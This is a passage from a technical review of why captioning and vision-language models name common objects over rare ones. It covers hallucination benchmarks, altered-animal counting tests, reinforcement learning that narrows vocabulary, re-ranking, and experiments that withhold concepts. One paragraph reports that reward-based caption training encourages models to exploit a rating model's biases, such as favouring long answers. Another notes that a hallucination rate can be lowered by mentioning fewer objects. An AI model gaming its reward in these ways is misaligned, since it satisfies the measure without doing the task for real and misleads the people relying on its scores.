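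The different tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. When a model writes a description, it has to produce the object's name, and common names have an advantage. A yes-or-no question already contains the rare name, and the model only has to reject it. A model that has learned little about ptarmigans beyond their connection with mountains may then answer "yes" because the image shows a mountain. So a rare word can be missing from a model's captions even though the model answers "yes" too often when asked about it. High scores on yes-or-no tests also don't show that a model will use the word.

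Such tests can also leave few real errors to study. PaliGemma was marked wrong for answering "yes" to only 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. Augustin and colleagues checked those pictures and found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were unclear.

A model can also associate an object with a particular picture from its training data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) masked objects in pictures that vision-language models had been trained on and asked the models whether the objects were there. The models often said "yes", and hallucinated more on pictures from their training data than on others. An object's overall frequency would not explain that difference.

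### Animals with an extra leg

Many of these mistakes have become rare on ordinary photographs. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 MS COCO pictures and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. When a recent model left out an important object, they asked the model about the object's location. They recorded a detection error if the model found nothing there and a recognition error if it gave the object the wrong name. If it named the object correctly, it had recognised the object but left it out of the description. Recent models made almost no errors of any of these kinds and almost no hallucinations. But the prompt asked for one sentence about what was happening and told the models to skip objects that did not help explain it, so the models had little reason to name anything obscure.

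Atypical pictures are harder for models because the usual answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 23 familiar birds with three legs and 68 familiar mammals with five. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but only 2.12% of those about the altered animals. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers were the usual, wrong ones.

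Vision encoders seemed to capture the number of legs, since a simple classifier trained on their output got the counts right 95.26% of the time. This evidence is limited because the five models are proprietary, so the classifier must have used the encoders of other models. It may also have picked up traces of the image editing as well as the legs.

Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points and cut the share of usual answers by 41 points. About half of the answers that changed from the usual one were therefore still wrong, which suggests that the models were also bad at counting.

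*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. It uses mostly small numbers to try to rule out difficulty with counting. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their mistakes on the altered pictures they gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

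Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself must have triggered the expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, as did telling the models that some pictures might be unrealistic. Making the open models attend more to the relevant parts added 3.3 points, even with the best of twelve settings for each. They conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. That seems right for some of the mistakes, but each gain is small next to a drop of 42 points, and weak vision could still explain the rest.

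The main results also come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

Models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when the picture had an extra one (22% to 36%). A missing leg leaves only a gap, so it may provide weaker visual evidence than an extra leg, and models may rely more on what they expect. These expectations come from what models have learned about animals in general. Neither study counted how often "four legs" appears in the training data, so the results cannot be attributed to word frequency itself.

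Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tested vision and expectation separately. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an out-of-place object, and asked models whether it was present. Most models missed the object less often when the picture was cropped around it, which suggests they had trouble finding it in a cluttered scene. Even in the close-ups, GPT-5.2 missed 12.5% of the objects and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 11.3%, which neither clutter nor a misleading question can explain. To strengthen the expectation, the researchers added statements such as "I am certain there is no" such object to the question. Many open models then denied objects they had previously reported. This measures how easily a user's claim can sway a model, not how strongly common words in its training data affect its answers.

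## Experiments that change the training objective or the decoding

If a captioning model has learned a word but seldom chooses it, changing how the model chooses words should make it use the word more often, without any new training captions. Several groups have tested this by changing the training objective or the decoding while keeping the captions, and often most of the network, the same. The most widely used of these changes made the vocabulary smaller.

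### Rewarding whole captions

Cross-entropy training scores a model one word at a time. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training that many later models add, scores the finished caption. The model samples a caption $w^s$ for a training image, and a program computes the caption's CIDEr score against the human captions. The weights then change according to

$$\nabla L \approx -\,(r(w^s) - b)\,\nabla \log p(w^s \mid I)$$

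where $r(w^s)$ is the CIDEr score of the sampled caption and $b$ is the score of the model's own greedy caption. If the sampled caption beats the greedy one, training makes its words more probable. If it does worse, training makes them less probable.

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, explain why reinforcement learning narrows the vocabulary. The model can be rewarded only for words it samples. Cross-entropy training has already made it favour frequent words, so it samples and is rewarded for those words more often, which makes them even more probable.

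A simplified case with a single word to choose gives an idea of the size of the effect. The average update to a word's score is then proportional to

$$p_w\,(r_w - \bar r)$$

where $r_w$ is the reward for choosing the word and $\bar r$ the average reward over the model's choices. Suppose "statue" has a probability of 0.01 and would earn 0.5 more than the average. Its score rises by 0.005 units per step on average. Under cross-entropy it rises by 0.99 units whenever an annotator wrote the word. The rare updates are also noisy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if only an event of probability $\varepsilon$ earns any reward, the ratio of signal to noise in the updates is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 1% for something the model samples once in 10,000 tries. (CIDEr gives some credit to most captions, so the bound applies only loosely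 here.)

CIDEr gives extra weight to word sequences that appear in the captions of few images, so a rare word that matches a human caption raises the score more than a common one. But the model gets this benefit only if it samples the word and at least one of about five annotators wrote it.

Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for every MS COCO training image and grouped the words by their frequency in the human captions. After reinforcement learning, the model's captions used words from the most frequent groups much more often than human captions or captions sampled from a model trained only with cross-entropy.

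Chen and Jin (2020), in *Better Captioning with Sequence-Level Exploration*, reach a similar result by analysing the training objective. The expected reward is the sum of each possible caption's quality times its probability, which is a form of precision. It does not measure recall, the share of the good captions that the model can produce. A model that always writes one good caption therefore scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over ten equally good ones. Reinforcement learning raised the average CIDEr score of five sampled captions from 74.2 to 114.6, while the ratio of distinct words to total words in those captions fell from 0.57 to 0.25. For one picture of surfers, four of the five captions were identical and the fifth only replaced "with" by "holding".

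### Retraining only the last layer

One reinforcement-trained model wrote the same caption for four different pictures of boats. It never used "tied" or "docked" in the evaluation, though those words would have distinguished the pictures. Honda and colleagues suspected that the network could tell such pictures apart and that the problem was in its last layer, which scores the words. They froze everything below the last layer in finished models and retrained that layer for a single pass through the same human captions. This took about ten minutes on one GPU, whereas the reinforcement learning for their largest main model took about 80 hours.

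They tried two versions. Simple fine-tuning uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the human captions. These contain more rare words than anything the model would sample for itself. Weighted fine-tuning adds a second, frozen copy of the reinforcement-trained model and multiplies the two sets of probabilities:

$$q(w) \propto p(w) \times p'(w)^{\beta'} \qquad L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(w_t)$$

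Here $p$ comes from the copy in training, $p'$ from the frozen copy, and $w_t$ is the annotator's word at position $t$ of a caption with $T$ words. The setting $\beta'$, which was 0.1 or 1, controls how much the frozen copy counts.

Suppose the only possible words are "man" and "statue", both copies start with probabilities of 0.9 for "man" and 0.1 for "statue", and $\beta'$ is 1. If the annotator wrote "statue", the ordinary loss is 2.30 and the weighted loss is 4.41. If the annotator wrote "man", the ordinary loss is 0.11 and the weighted loss is 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on words to which the frozen model gives too little probability, and words to which it already gives high probability have little effect. This resembles logit adjustment, with the frozen model's probabilities in place of the class frequencies.

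The table gives results for a Transformer captioning model on the 5,000 MS COCO test images, with a beam size of five. To measure how well each caption singles out its picture, a separate retrieval model ranked all the test images by how well they matched the caption. The RefCLIPS score uses CLIP to compare the caption with the picture and with the human captions.

| Transformer model | Distinct words | CIDEr | RefCLIPS | Right image ranked first |
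|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 935 | 112.2 | 80.9 | 26.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 753 | 127.7 | 81.3 | 26.6% |
| Then simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 118.7 | 81.5 | 30.6% |
| Then weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 103.1 | 81.2 | 32.5% |
| Weighted, frozen copy also used in decoding | 1,964 | 107.3 | 81.5 | 33.5% |

Simple fine-tuning nearly doubled the vocabulary while changing only the last layer. The decoder's output must therefore already have carried enough information for the model to use hundreds of words it had never written. This is the most direct evidence so far that a captioning model can learn more words than it uses. Two older LSTM models showed the same pattern, as did VinVL, a stronger model pretrained on far more data, whose vocabulary grew from 1,126 distinct words to 1,834.

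Honda and colleagues conclude that limited vocabulary was the main reason these models' captions were so generic. However, the first two rows of the table show that the cross-entropy model's captions were no better at identifying their pictures than the reinforcement-trained model's, even though they used 24% more distinct words. The cross-entropy model was also trained on the same captions as the fine-tuned models, yet had a smaller vocabulary. Perhaps reinforcement learning improves the lower layers but harms the last one, which would make it useful to do reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning second.

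Changing the decoding alone did less. Honda and colleagues tried nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 95%. The Transformer's vocabulary grew from 753 to 1,053 words, but the retrieval model ranked the right image first for only 26.9% of captions. The vocabulary of Att2in, one of the LSTM models, grew only from 445 to 475 words. Reinforcement learning had apparently left so little probability on other words that sampling seldom chose them.

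Automatic scores gave conflicting results on whether the captions had become worse, so Honda and colleagues also had five crowd workers rate the captions for each of 50 test images, with 5 as the best score.

| | Distinctiveness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3.00 (fixed as the baseline) | 4.42 | 4.83 |
| After weighted fine-tuning | 3.34 | 4.45 | 4.84 |

The gain in distinctiveness was statistically significant, and correctness and fluency did not fall. But fifty images are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, particularly on rare words, which appear in only some of the captions.

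One weakness of the method is that it favours words that are rare in the captions, and a rare word isn't always a specific one. Honda and colleagues give an example in which the original model wrote "a sheep laying on the grass in a field" and the fine-tuned one wrote "an animal that is laying down on some grass". "Animal" is less frequent than "sheep" in MS COCO, and "furniture" less frequent than "couch", because people prefer basic-level names.

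### Scores that favour common words

Human captions score only 88.4 on CIDEr, so the fall from 127.7 to 103.1 is less serious than it looks. Honda and colleagues got the human score by comparing one human caption per test image with the others. Having one reference fewer probably lowered it by a few points, but not by the 39 that separate it from 127.7. On RefCLIPS, the human captions scored 82.0, higher than all the Transformer models in the table.

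CIDEr gives no credit for a correct word that none of the annotators happened to write. The reinforcement-trained Transformer wrote about 1.6 such words per caption, compared with 2.4 for the version with weighted fine-tuning and 3.6 for people. For a picture of a sleeping dog, the original model's "a dog laying on top of a couch" scored 133.3, while the fine-tuned model's "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion" scored 38.7, although it was correct and more informative.

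SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations instead of word sequences, can score a list of common objects as highly as a distinctive caption. Wang and colleagues, who found that the UpDown model gave stock captions a higher probability than correct ones, built a deliberately crude captioning system from an object detector limited to ten common classes (man, person, tree, ground, shirt, wall, sky, window, building and head) and a template of the form "There is a tree, wall and person". On 1,076 images it scored 0.11, while a captioning model trained with a reward for distinctive captions scored 0.10 with longer sentences. With 500 classes, the detector scored at least 0.3.

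The comparison is somewhat unfair to the captioning model. The correct answers came from Visual Genome, where annotators describe many small regions of each picture, including walls and heads. The model learned from MS COCO captions, whose writers were told to leave out unimportant details. Even so, SPICE gives "tree" and "gazebo" equal weight, and common things are easier to get right.

Wang and colleagues proposed a correction called SPICE-U. It gives each concept a uniqueness value, the share of training images whose captions do not mention it. Captions for 28,186 of the 113,287 training images mention "tree", so its value is 0.75. The score compares the concepts in a caption with the most and least unique ones that a caption of the same length could have named. For a picture with a person, a table and an elephant, "There is a table" and "There is an elephant" both score 0.5 on SPICE,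 but 0.51 and 0.67 respectively on SPICE-U. A caption earns no bonus for naming something unusual that isn't in the picture.

These biases affect training as well as evaluation, because researchers who use CIDEr scores to choose a beam size, stopping point or reward tend to get the more conventional model.

### Re-ranking by mutual information

A simpler experiment leaves the captioning model alone and changes only which of its candidate captions wins. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual choice, the caption $s$ with the highest $\log P(s \mid I)$, with the one that has the highest

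$$\log P(s \mid I) - \lambda \log P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the caption without the picture, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. Apart from a term that is the same for every caption, the formula equals $(1-\lambda)\log P(s \mid I) + \lambda \log P(I \mid s)$. A higher $\lambda$ therefore gives more weight to how well the caption predicts the picture.

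In an invented example, beam search produces two captions. "A man standing in a park" has a log probability of −6 given the picture and −9 without it, and "a statue standing in a park" has −7.5 and −13.6. Each caption's score is the first number minus $\lambda$ times the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the man caption scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the man caption scores −6 + 3.6 = −2.4 and the statue caption scores −7.5 + 5.4 = −2.1, so the statue caption is chosen.

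Wang and colleagues applied this to the ten best captions from beam search for three captioning models. They tried three language models: one that uses only the frequency of each word, an LSTM that also uses the preceding words, and a combination of the two. The table gives the results for the combination. The hallucination column gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object.

| Model | SPICE-U | Captions with a hallucinated object | CIDEr |
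|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 23.7 → 25.3 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 108.1 → 106.4 |
| Model trained for distinctive captions | 23.7 → 24.5 | 11.9 → 10.8 | 112.4 → 110.9 |
| AoA | 26.0 → 26.5 | 10.4 → 9.3 | 129.1 → 128.2 |

The gains are small but consistent, and hallucinations became rarer even though the method favours less probable sentences. This makes sense if some hallucinated objects come from the language prior. For UpDown, word frequencies alone raised SPICE-U to 25.1, more than the LSTM did (24.5), so most of the benefit came from penalising frequent words. Part of the improvement may also come from caption length, because each extra word lowers $P(s)$ and subtracting $\log P(s)$ therefore favours longer captions.

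In one printed example, AoA's caption describes a woman sitting on a bench, and the re-ranked caption adds that she is next to a statue. "Statue" was therefore already in one of the ten candidates, but that candidate had a lower probability than the one AoA chose. In another example, re-ranking only changed a "group" of giraffes to a "herd". Re-ranking can't help when none of the ten candidates contains the right word.

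Later methods apply the same subtraction at every word instead of once per caption. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) runs a vision-language model with and without the image and penalises words that are probable without it. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) replaces the run without an image with a run on a second, unrelated image, assuming that the language prior stays much the same from one image to another. This makes generation about 10% slower. Both methods are meant to reduce hallucinated objects. Decoding of this type often includes a plausibility limit, which discards any word that has a very low probability under the full model. The limit keeps the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it also prevents the method from recovering a rare word whose initial probability is too low.

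### Diversity against accuracy

Luo and Shakhnarovich also tested temperatures between the two extremes on a model trained with cross-entropy. The results give an idea of how many mistakes come with a wider vocabulary. The SPICE scores are for the most probable of the five captions per image.

| Temperature | Distinct words | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1,219 | 0.187 |
| 0.5 | 1,683 | 0.183 |
| 0.8 | 3,206 | 0.166 |
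| 1 | 4,875 | 0.144 |

Raising the temperature from 0.33 to 0.5 added a few hundred words to the vocabulary, an increase of 38%, and lowered SPICE by only 2%. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 nearly tripled the vocabulary but lowered SPICE by 21%. The model may use some of the rarer words accurately and produce others mostly by chance. SPICE undervalues unusual words, so the true loss of accuracy may be smaller.

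The adversarial system by Shetty and colleagues, which had the largest vocabulary in the 2018 count, used 2,671 distinct words with a SPICE score of 0.166. The ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 matched that score with 3,206 words, so changing one decoding setting achieved much of what adversarial training did.

After reinforcement learning, raising the temperature made the captions more varied, but they were less accurate than the cross-entropy model's at every level of diversity. Luo and Shakhnarovich suggest that training on CIDEr concentrates probability on a few words and leaves the rest in a noisy order, so a higher temperature mostly lets in bad words. Restricting the choice to the few most probable words helped somewhat. The result explains why Honda and colleagues had to retrain the last layer, because the order of the less probable words no longer reflected the picture well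 enough.

### Newer rewards and preference training

Current vision-language models often go through preference training, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers and training makes such answers more probable. This training can also favour conventional wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward that captured these preferences perfectly would pass the bias on, and more data would not remove it.

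Preference training to reduce hallucination can also make a model mention fewer of the objects in a picture. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that had this training. All four hallucinated less, but the share of the objects in the pictures that they mentioned fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. A measure that combines hallucination and coverage showed no significant gain for any of them on the main test. The hallucination rate is a share of the objects mentioned, so a model can lower it by naming only the objects it is most likely to get right. The test covers common objects, so the effect on rare names might well be larger.

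Much of the training signal in preference training also comes from words that carry little information. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, 2026) found that 69 token types made up 55.1% of the text in a widely used set of preference data. Ignoring the most frequent tokens when computing the training signal gave better answers on three standard tests. The models were text-only and the tests scored whole answers, so it is unclear whether the models also used more rare words.

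Newer caption rewards are designed to avoid relying on human reference sentences. Honda and colleagues tested one that combined a CLIP score for how well a caption matches its picture with a grammar score. The retrieval model then ranked the right image first for 44.2% of captions, compared with 27.1% after training on CIDEr. But the captions grew from 9.5 to 13.0 words, and the model used only 952 distinct words, compared with 1,174 for the same network trained only with cross-entropy. The retrieval gain came mostly from mentioning more things in ordinary words. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) reports that a similar approach replaced vague adjectives with visual ones without showing the model new text, but the new adjectives were mainly colours, which are not rare.

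*CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption according to how well a language model without access to the image can use it to answer multiple-choice questions. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. It also warns that rewards based on another model's ratings encourage the captioning model to exploit that model's biases, such as a bias toward long answers. A question-based reward favors the word "statue" only if some question depends on it, and "a stone figure of a man" might earn the same reward.

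*RubiCap* (2026) tests its reward under word limits. With captions of at most 100 words, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher than the model it started from on a test of how many questions can be answered from a caption. The gain can't come from length alone, but it may reflect better choices about what to mention as much as better naming. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for captions has also led to overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations, and it tries to counter these problems with separate rewards for completeness and correctness.

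### Rewarding specific names

Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, tested how specifically the vision-language model Qwen2.5VL-7B names the main object in photographs of flowers, dishes and pets. Another language model judged whether each answer was wrong, generic ("dog" for a Samoyed), somewhat less specific than the correct label, or fully specific. They then asked for 64 answers per picture and kept the best one.

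| Flowers, dishes and pets | Fully specific | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| Best of 64 answers | 74.2% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| One answer after the new training | 69.0% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

Angheben and colleagues conclude that the model has learned many more specific names than it gives, and suspect that generic names are more frequent in its training data. The best-of-64 figure overstates how much it has learned, because the judge sees the correct label when picking the best answer. A model that guesses the right breed only 5% of the time would still get it at least once in 64 tries for 96% of pictures.

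The training result is stronger evidence because the training supplied none of the names the model needed for the test. Angheben and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on the flowers, dishes and pets. Fully specific answers rose from 39.5% to 69.0%, and wrong answers stayed level.

The reward gave an answer a point if it was at least as specific as the best of the ten answers the model had just given for the same picture, so "bird" earned the point if the model had given nothing better. A simpler reward that gave points only for fully specific answers raised wrong answers on the test pictures to 21.5%, because it made the model guess. Asking the model to "be specific" raised fully specific answers to 51.2% and wrong ones to 16.8%.

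The results were less favourable for car models and aircraft types. Fully specific answers rose from 4.0% to 26.2%, but wrong answers also rose, from 8.1% to 14.5%, and even the best of 64 answers was generic for 24.6% of the pictures. Some of the missing names may have had a probability too low to turn up in 64 tries, and the model had probably never connected others with a picture. A new reward or decoding method cannot supply the latter, because it only redistributes probability among words the model already links to the image. The same limit applies to the models that Honda and colleagues retrained, because a frequency cut-off of five had deleted the rarer words and changing the last layer could not bring them back.

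## Experiments that withhold or add examples of a word

Researchers can test whether a model needs examples of a word by removing them, retraining the model and checking what it writes in place of the word. Gideoni, Gelberg, Rudner and Gal ran a careful version of this test in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026). They joined image networks that could already recognise zebras to language models that had already learned the word "zebra". The training data lacked only the image-text pairs that would have connected the two.

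### Zebras without captions

The withheld concepts were simple things whose names have no synonyms. The small models were trained without examples of zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. The experiment with the much larger LLaVA-1.5-7B added ten more concepts, including violins, flamingos and volcanoes, and used three versions of the model, each trained without five of the fifteen.

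Gideoni and colleagues replaced CLIP, LLaVA's usual image encoder, with one trained only to classify photographs, because CLIP learns from captions and would already have linked zebras to the word "zebra". In their small captioning model, a single linear layer (the adapter) turned the output of an image classifier into input for the language model GPT-2. They trained only this layer, using MS COCO. They also built a small retrieval model that, instead of writing captions, ranks 1,000 labels by how well they fit the picture.

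The test used about 100 pictures per concept from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the models that write text, a concept counted as detected if its name appeared in the answer.

| Model | Detected, concepts withheld | Detected, full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

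More elaborate adapters barely helped the small captioning model, which reached 2.2% at best.

The LLaVA version trained without examples of pizza described a picture of one as a large, round pie with a crust. A woman with an umbrella was described as holding "a colorful kite", as was a boy standing in the rain. Bananas on a cart were called apples, one zebra was called a giraffe, and another was called "a black and white striped giraffe". A toothbrush by a bathroom sink was still named correctly.

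In most of these mistakes, as with the statue captioned as a person, the model used a familiar word for something similar in appearance or function. In the striped giraffe caption, information about the stripes evidently reached the language model. It could still recognise zebras from a verbal description, but it wrote "giraffe".

### Twenty stray toothbrushes

To remove a concept such as "zebra" from a large dataset, Gideoni and colleagues deleted every image-text pair whose text contained the name. They also deleted every picture that CLIP judged similar enough to "a photo of a zebra", because the caption of a zebra picture may not mention the zebra or may call it a giraffe. Together the two filters removed at most 9% of a dataset.

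At first the researchers searched for "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", so about 20 pairs got through, and LLaVA then detected toothbrushes much more often. They fixed this but suspect other leaks. LLaVA detected pizza far more often than any other withheld concept, and its accuracy on pizza fell to around half when they made the picture filter stricter. Leaked examples could explain that drop, though a stricter filter presumably also removes pictures that merely resemble the concept and might have helped the model. The 21.5% therefore probably overestimates what LLaVA can do with no paired examples.

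LLaVA might also have guessed some names from context, such as a toothbrush after mentioning a mirror and toothpaste. When it was asked for only the main object, in at most eight tokens, the detection rate was almost unchanged at 19.6%, so such guesses explain little of the result.

### Why the two halves did not connect

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by comparing it with translation. Earlier research found that a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors could translate words missing from the map's training data. This works because the vectors are arranged similarly in the two languages, so a new word's position follows from the positions of its neighbours. An adapter between pictures and text could likewise connect pictures of zebras to the word "zebra" without training examples of them if picture and text vectors had the same arrangement.

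Gideoni and colleagues found that image and text models arrange their vectors differently. In one example, two photographs of city streets had a similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Two pictures of small birds on branches had nearly identical caption vectors (0.97) but unrelated image vectors (−0.06). Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" also hold much better in text than in pictures. Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist however large the models become, because a picture and its caption contain different information.

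The explanation fits the small captioning model well. GPT-2's weights never changed, so caption training can't have lowered the weights of "zebra", and the problem must be in what the adapter passed on. The explanation is less certain for LLaVA, because the second stage of training also adjusted the language model, on text that never mentioned the missing concepts. The paper also compares 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose encoders matched the language model better scored higher on tests such as counting the legs of altered animals, but this is only a correlation. Nobody has yet shown that fixing the mismatch restores the missing names.

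### Borrowing a word from its neighbours

Removing objects from caption data goes back to Hendricks, Venugopalan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Captioning*. They took the MS COCO training set and deleted every image-caption pair that mentioned a bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase or zebra. To choose these eight, they grouped the 80 object categories by the similarity of their names and picked one from each group, so that similar objects remained in the data for each one removed.

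The experiment measured success with an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the model was correct when it used the word) and recall (how often it used the word when it should have). Two ordinary captioning models trained on the reduced data scored 0 out of 100. One described a microwave as "A white and black cat is sitting on a toilet".

Their remedy was to train the parts of the model on data that is easier to get than captions. An image classifier learned from pictures with labels, including labels for the eight objects. A language model learned from plain text that contained the eight words. Only the last layer needed pairs:

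$$p_w = \mathrm{softmax}(f_I W_I + f_L W_L + b)$$

Here $f_I$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for several hundred visual concepts, and $f_L$ summarises the words so far. The weights $W_I$ and $W_L$ turn these into a score for each word, and $b$ is a constant per word. A word that never appears in the pairs gets no useful weights in $W_I$, so Hendricks and colleagues copied the weights of the most similar known word. "Alpaca" gets the weights of "sheep", except that the alpaca classifier affects the score for "alpaca" as strongly as the sheep classifier affects that for "sheep", and neither classifier affects the other word.

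Suppose the classifier gives a picture 0.9 for alpaca and 0.05 for sheep, and the strength of the link is 5 (invented numbers). The picture then adds 4.5 to the score of "alpaca" and 0.25 to the score of "sheep". The scores are otherwise identical, so "alpaca" comes out about 70 times as probable. The copying gives the new word the same language prior as its neighbour, so only the picture makes one more probable than the other.

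The average F1 score rose from 0 to 39.8, compared with 54.8 for a model trained on all the pairs. The score was 79.9 for "zebra" but only 4.6 for "bottle". "Racket" scored 52.2, more than the 38.5 it scored with full training data. The model had copied the weights for "racket" from "tennis", a word that probably appears in most captions of tennis pictures, and this may have made the model more likely to use "racket". Copying the weights also led to bad grammar, as in "A man playing a racket on a court".

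The model also needed training on text without pictures. Without that training, it wrote "A zebra with several zebra and zebra of zebra". It had learned what zebras look like but not how to use the word in a sentence.

### Training on pictures, text and captions together

The copying step needs a suitable neighbour for every new word. Venugopalan, Mooney and colleagues (2016), in *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects*, removed it from their model, the Novel Object Captioner. An image network and a language model each give a score to every one of 72,700 words, and the model adds the two scores:

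$$P(w \mid I, c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{LM}(c) + f_{IM}(I)\big)_w$$

Adding the language model's and image network's scores before softmax amounts to multiplying probabilities, so it has the same form as the product of prior and visual evidence. The language model represents words by vectors computed from large text collections, in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. A language model that has learned to write "a bird sitting on a branch" therefore gives "woodpecker" a reasonable score in place of "bird", and the image network's score can then put "woodpecker" ahead.

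The full model's parts were trained together by minimising the sum of three losses, one for labelling pictures, one for predicting plain text and one for writing captions. The labelling loss mattered a great deal. On the eight withheld objects, the full model's F1 score was 48.8, but it fell to 25.4 without the labelling and plain-text losses. Freezing the image network during caption training, still without those two losses, brought the score back up to 39.7. Training on captions that never mention buses seems to erase part of what an image network has learned about buses, so missing words can damage a model's vision as well as its choice of words.

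The eight withheld objects are common things. To study naturally rare ones, Venugopalan and colleagues took 52 objects that the MS COCO captions seldom mention, from "bonsai" (5 mentions) and "teapot" (30) to "scarf" (144). These objects averaged 52 mentions, about as many as "statue" has in the much smaller Flickr8k. The median was 27, which may come from as few as six photographs.

On ImageNet pictures of these objects, a model trained only on MS COCO used the right word 2.93% of the time. The Novel Object Captioner, which also trained on outside pictures and text, used it 35.15% of the time. This large difference reflects more than exposure, because the outside data added pictures and text at once. The labelled pictures also came from ImageNet, like the test pictures, so the Novel Object Captioner was more familiar with that kind of photograph.

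For another 638 objects that MS COCO captions never mention, the model used the right name for 24.7% of the pictures and used 582 of the names at least once. Some of its failures were names that were too general, such as "bird" for a wren. Others were wrong, such as describing a man with a sitar (a long-necked string instrument) as holding "a baseball bat".

### Nearly 400 missing objects

In *nocaps*, Agrawal, Johnson and colleagues objected that withholding eight objects, picked for their similarity to known ones, makes the task too easy. Their 2019 benchmark has 15,100 pictures from the detection dataset Open Images, each with 11 human captions. The only captioned pictures models may train on are those in MS COCO, but they may also use text collections and Open Images training pictures in which annotators have marked the objects. The test includes 394 object classes that rarely or never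 appear in MS COCO captions.

The benchmark splits its pictures by how familiar their contents are. In-domain pictures show only objects that MS COCO captions cover well, out-of-domain pictures show only unfamiliar ones, and near-domain pictures mix the two. The table gives CIDEr scores on the test pictures.

| 2019 results | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, trained on MS COCO only | 74.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
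| UpDown with detected objects forced into the caption | 76.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| People | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 |

The improved version uses constrained beam search. An object detector trained on Open Images proposes up to three names, and the search accepts only captions that contain at least two of them. This more than doubled the score on unfamiliar objects. Replacing the detector's guesses with correct object labels raised the overall score on the validation pictures from 74.3 to 83.3. Human captions scored 87.1. Most of the remaining gap to human captions therefore came from errors in recognising objects or choosing which to mention.

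Forcing a captioning model to use a word does not make the rest of the sentence fit it. For a picture of a man with a gun, UpDown wrote that he was holding "a baseball bat". When forced to use "rifle", it wrote "a baseball rifle". On MS COCO pictures, forcing words this way lowered UpDown's score by about 20 points.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the forced version on the benchmark with and without word representations from a language model trained on much more text. The representations raised the score only on out-of-domain pictures, from 66.4 to 71.7. The researchers infer that a few mentions in MS COCO are enough for a model to learn how to use a word in a sentence. But plain UpDown's poor score on the same pictures suggests that those few mentions are not enough for it to learn what the object looks like.

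The people who wrote the human captions saw a list of the objects in each picture, which may have raised their scores on rare objects. The researchers added the list after a trial run in which people called a red panda "a brown rodent" and a gondola "a boat". Like the models, people use a more common name when they don't know the right one.

These model scores are mostly of historical interest. The main leaderboard does not allow models trained on any other human-written captions, so models trained on web captions belong on a separate one. A high score there would not show that a model can name something without paired examples, because web data probably includes captioned pictures of most of the 394 classes.

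### Familiar words in unfamiliar pairs

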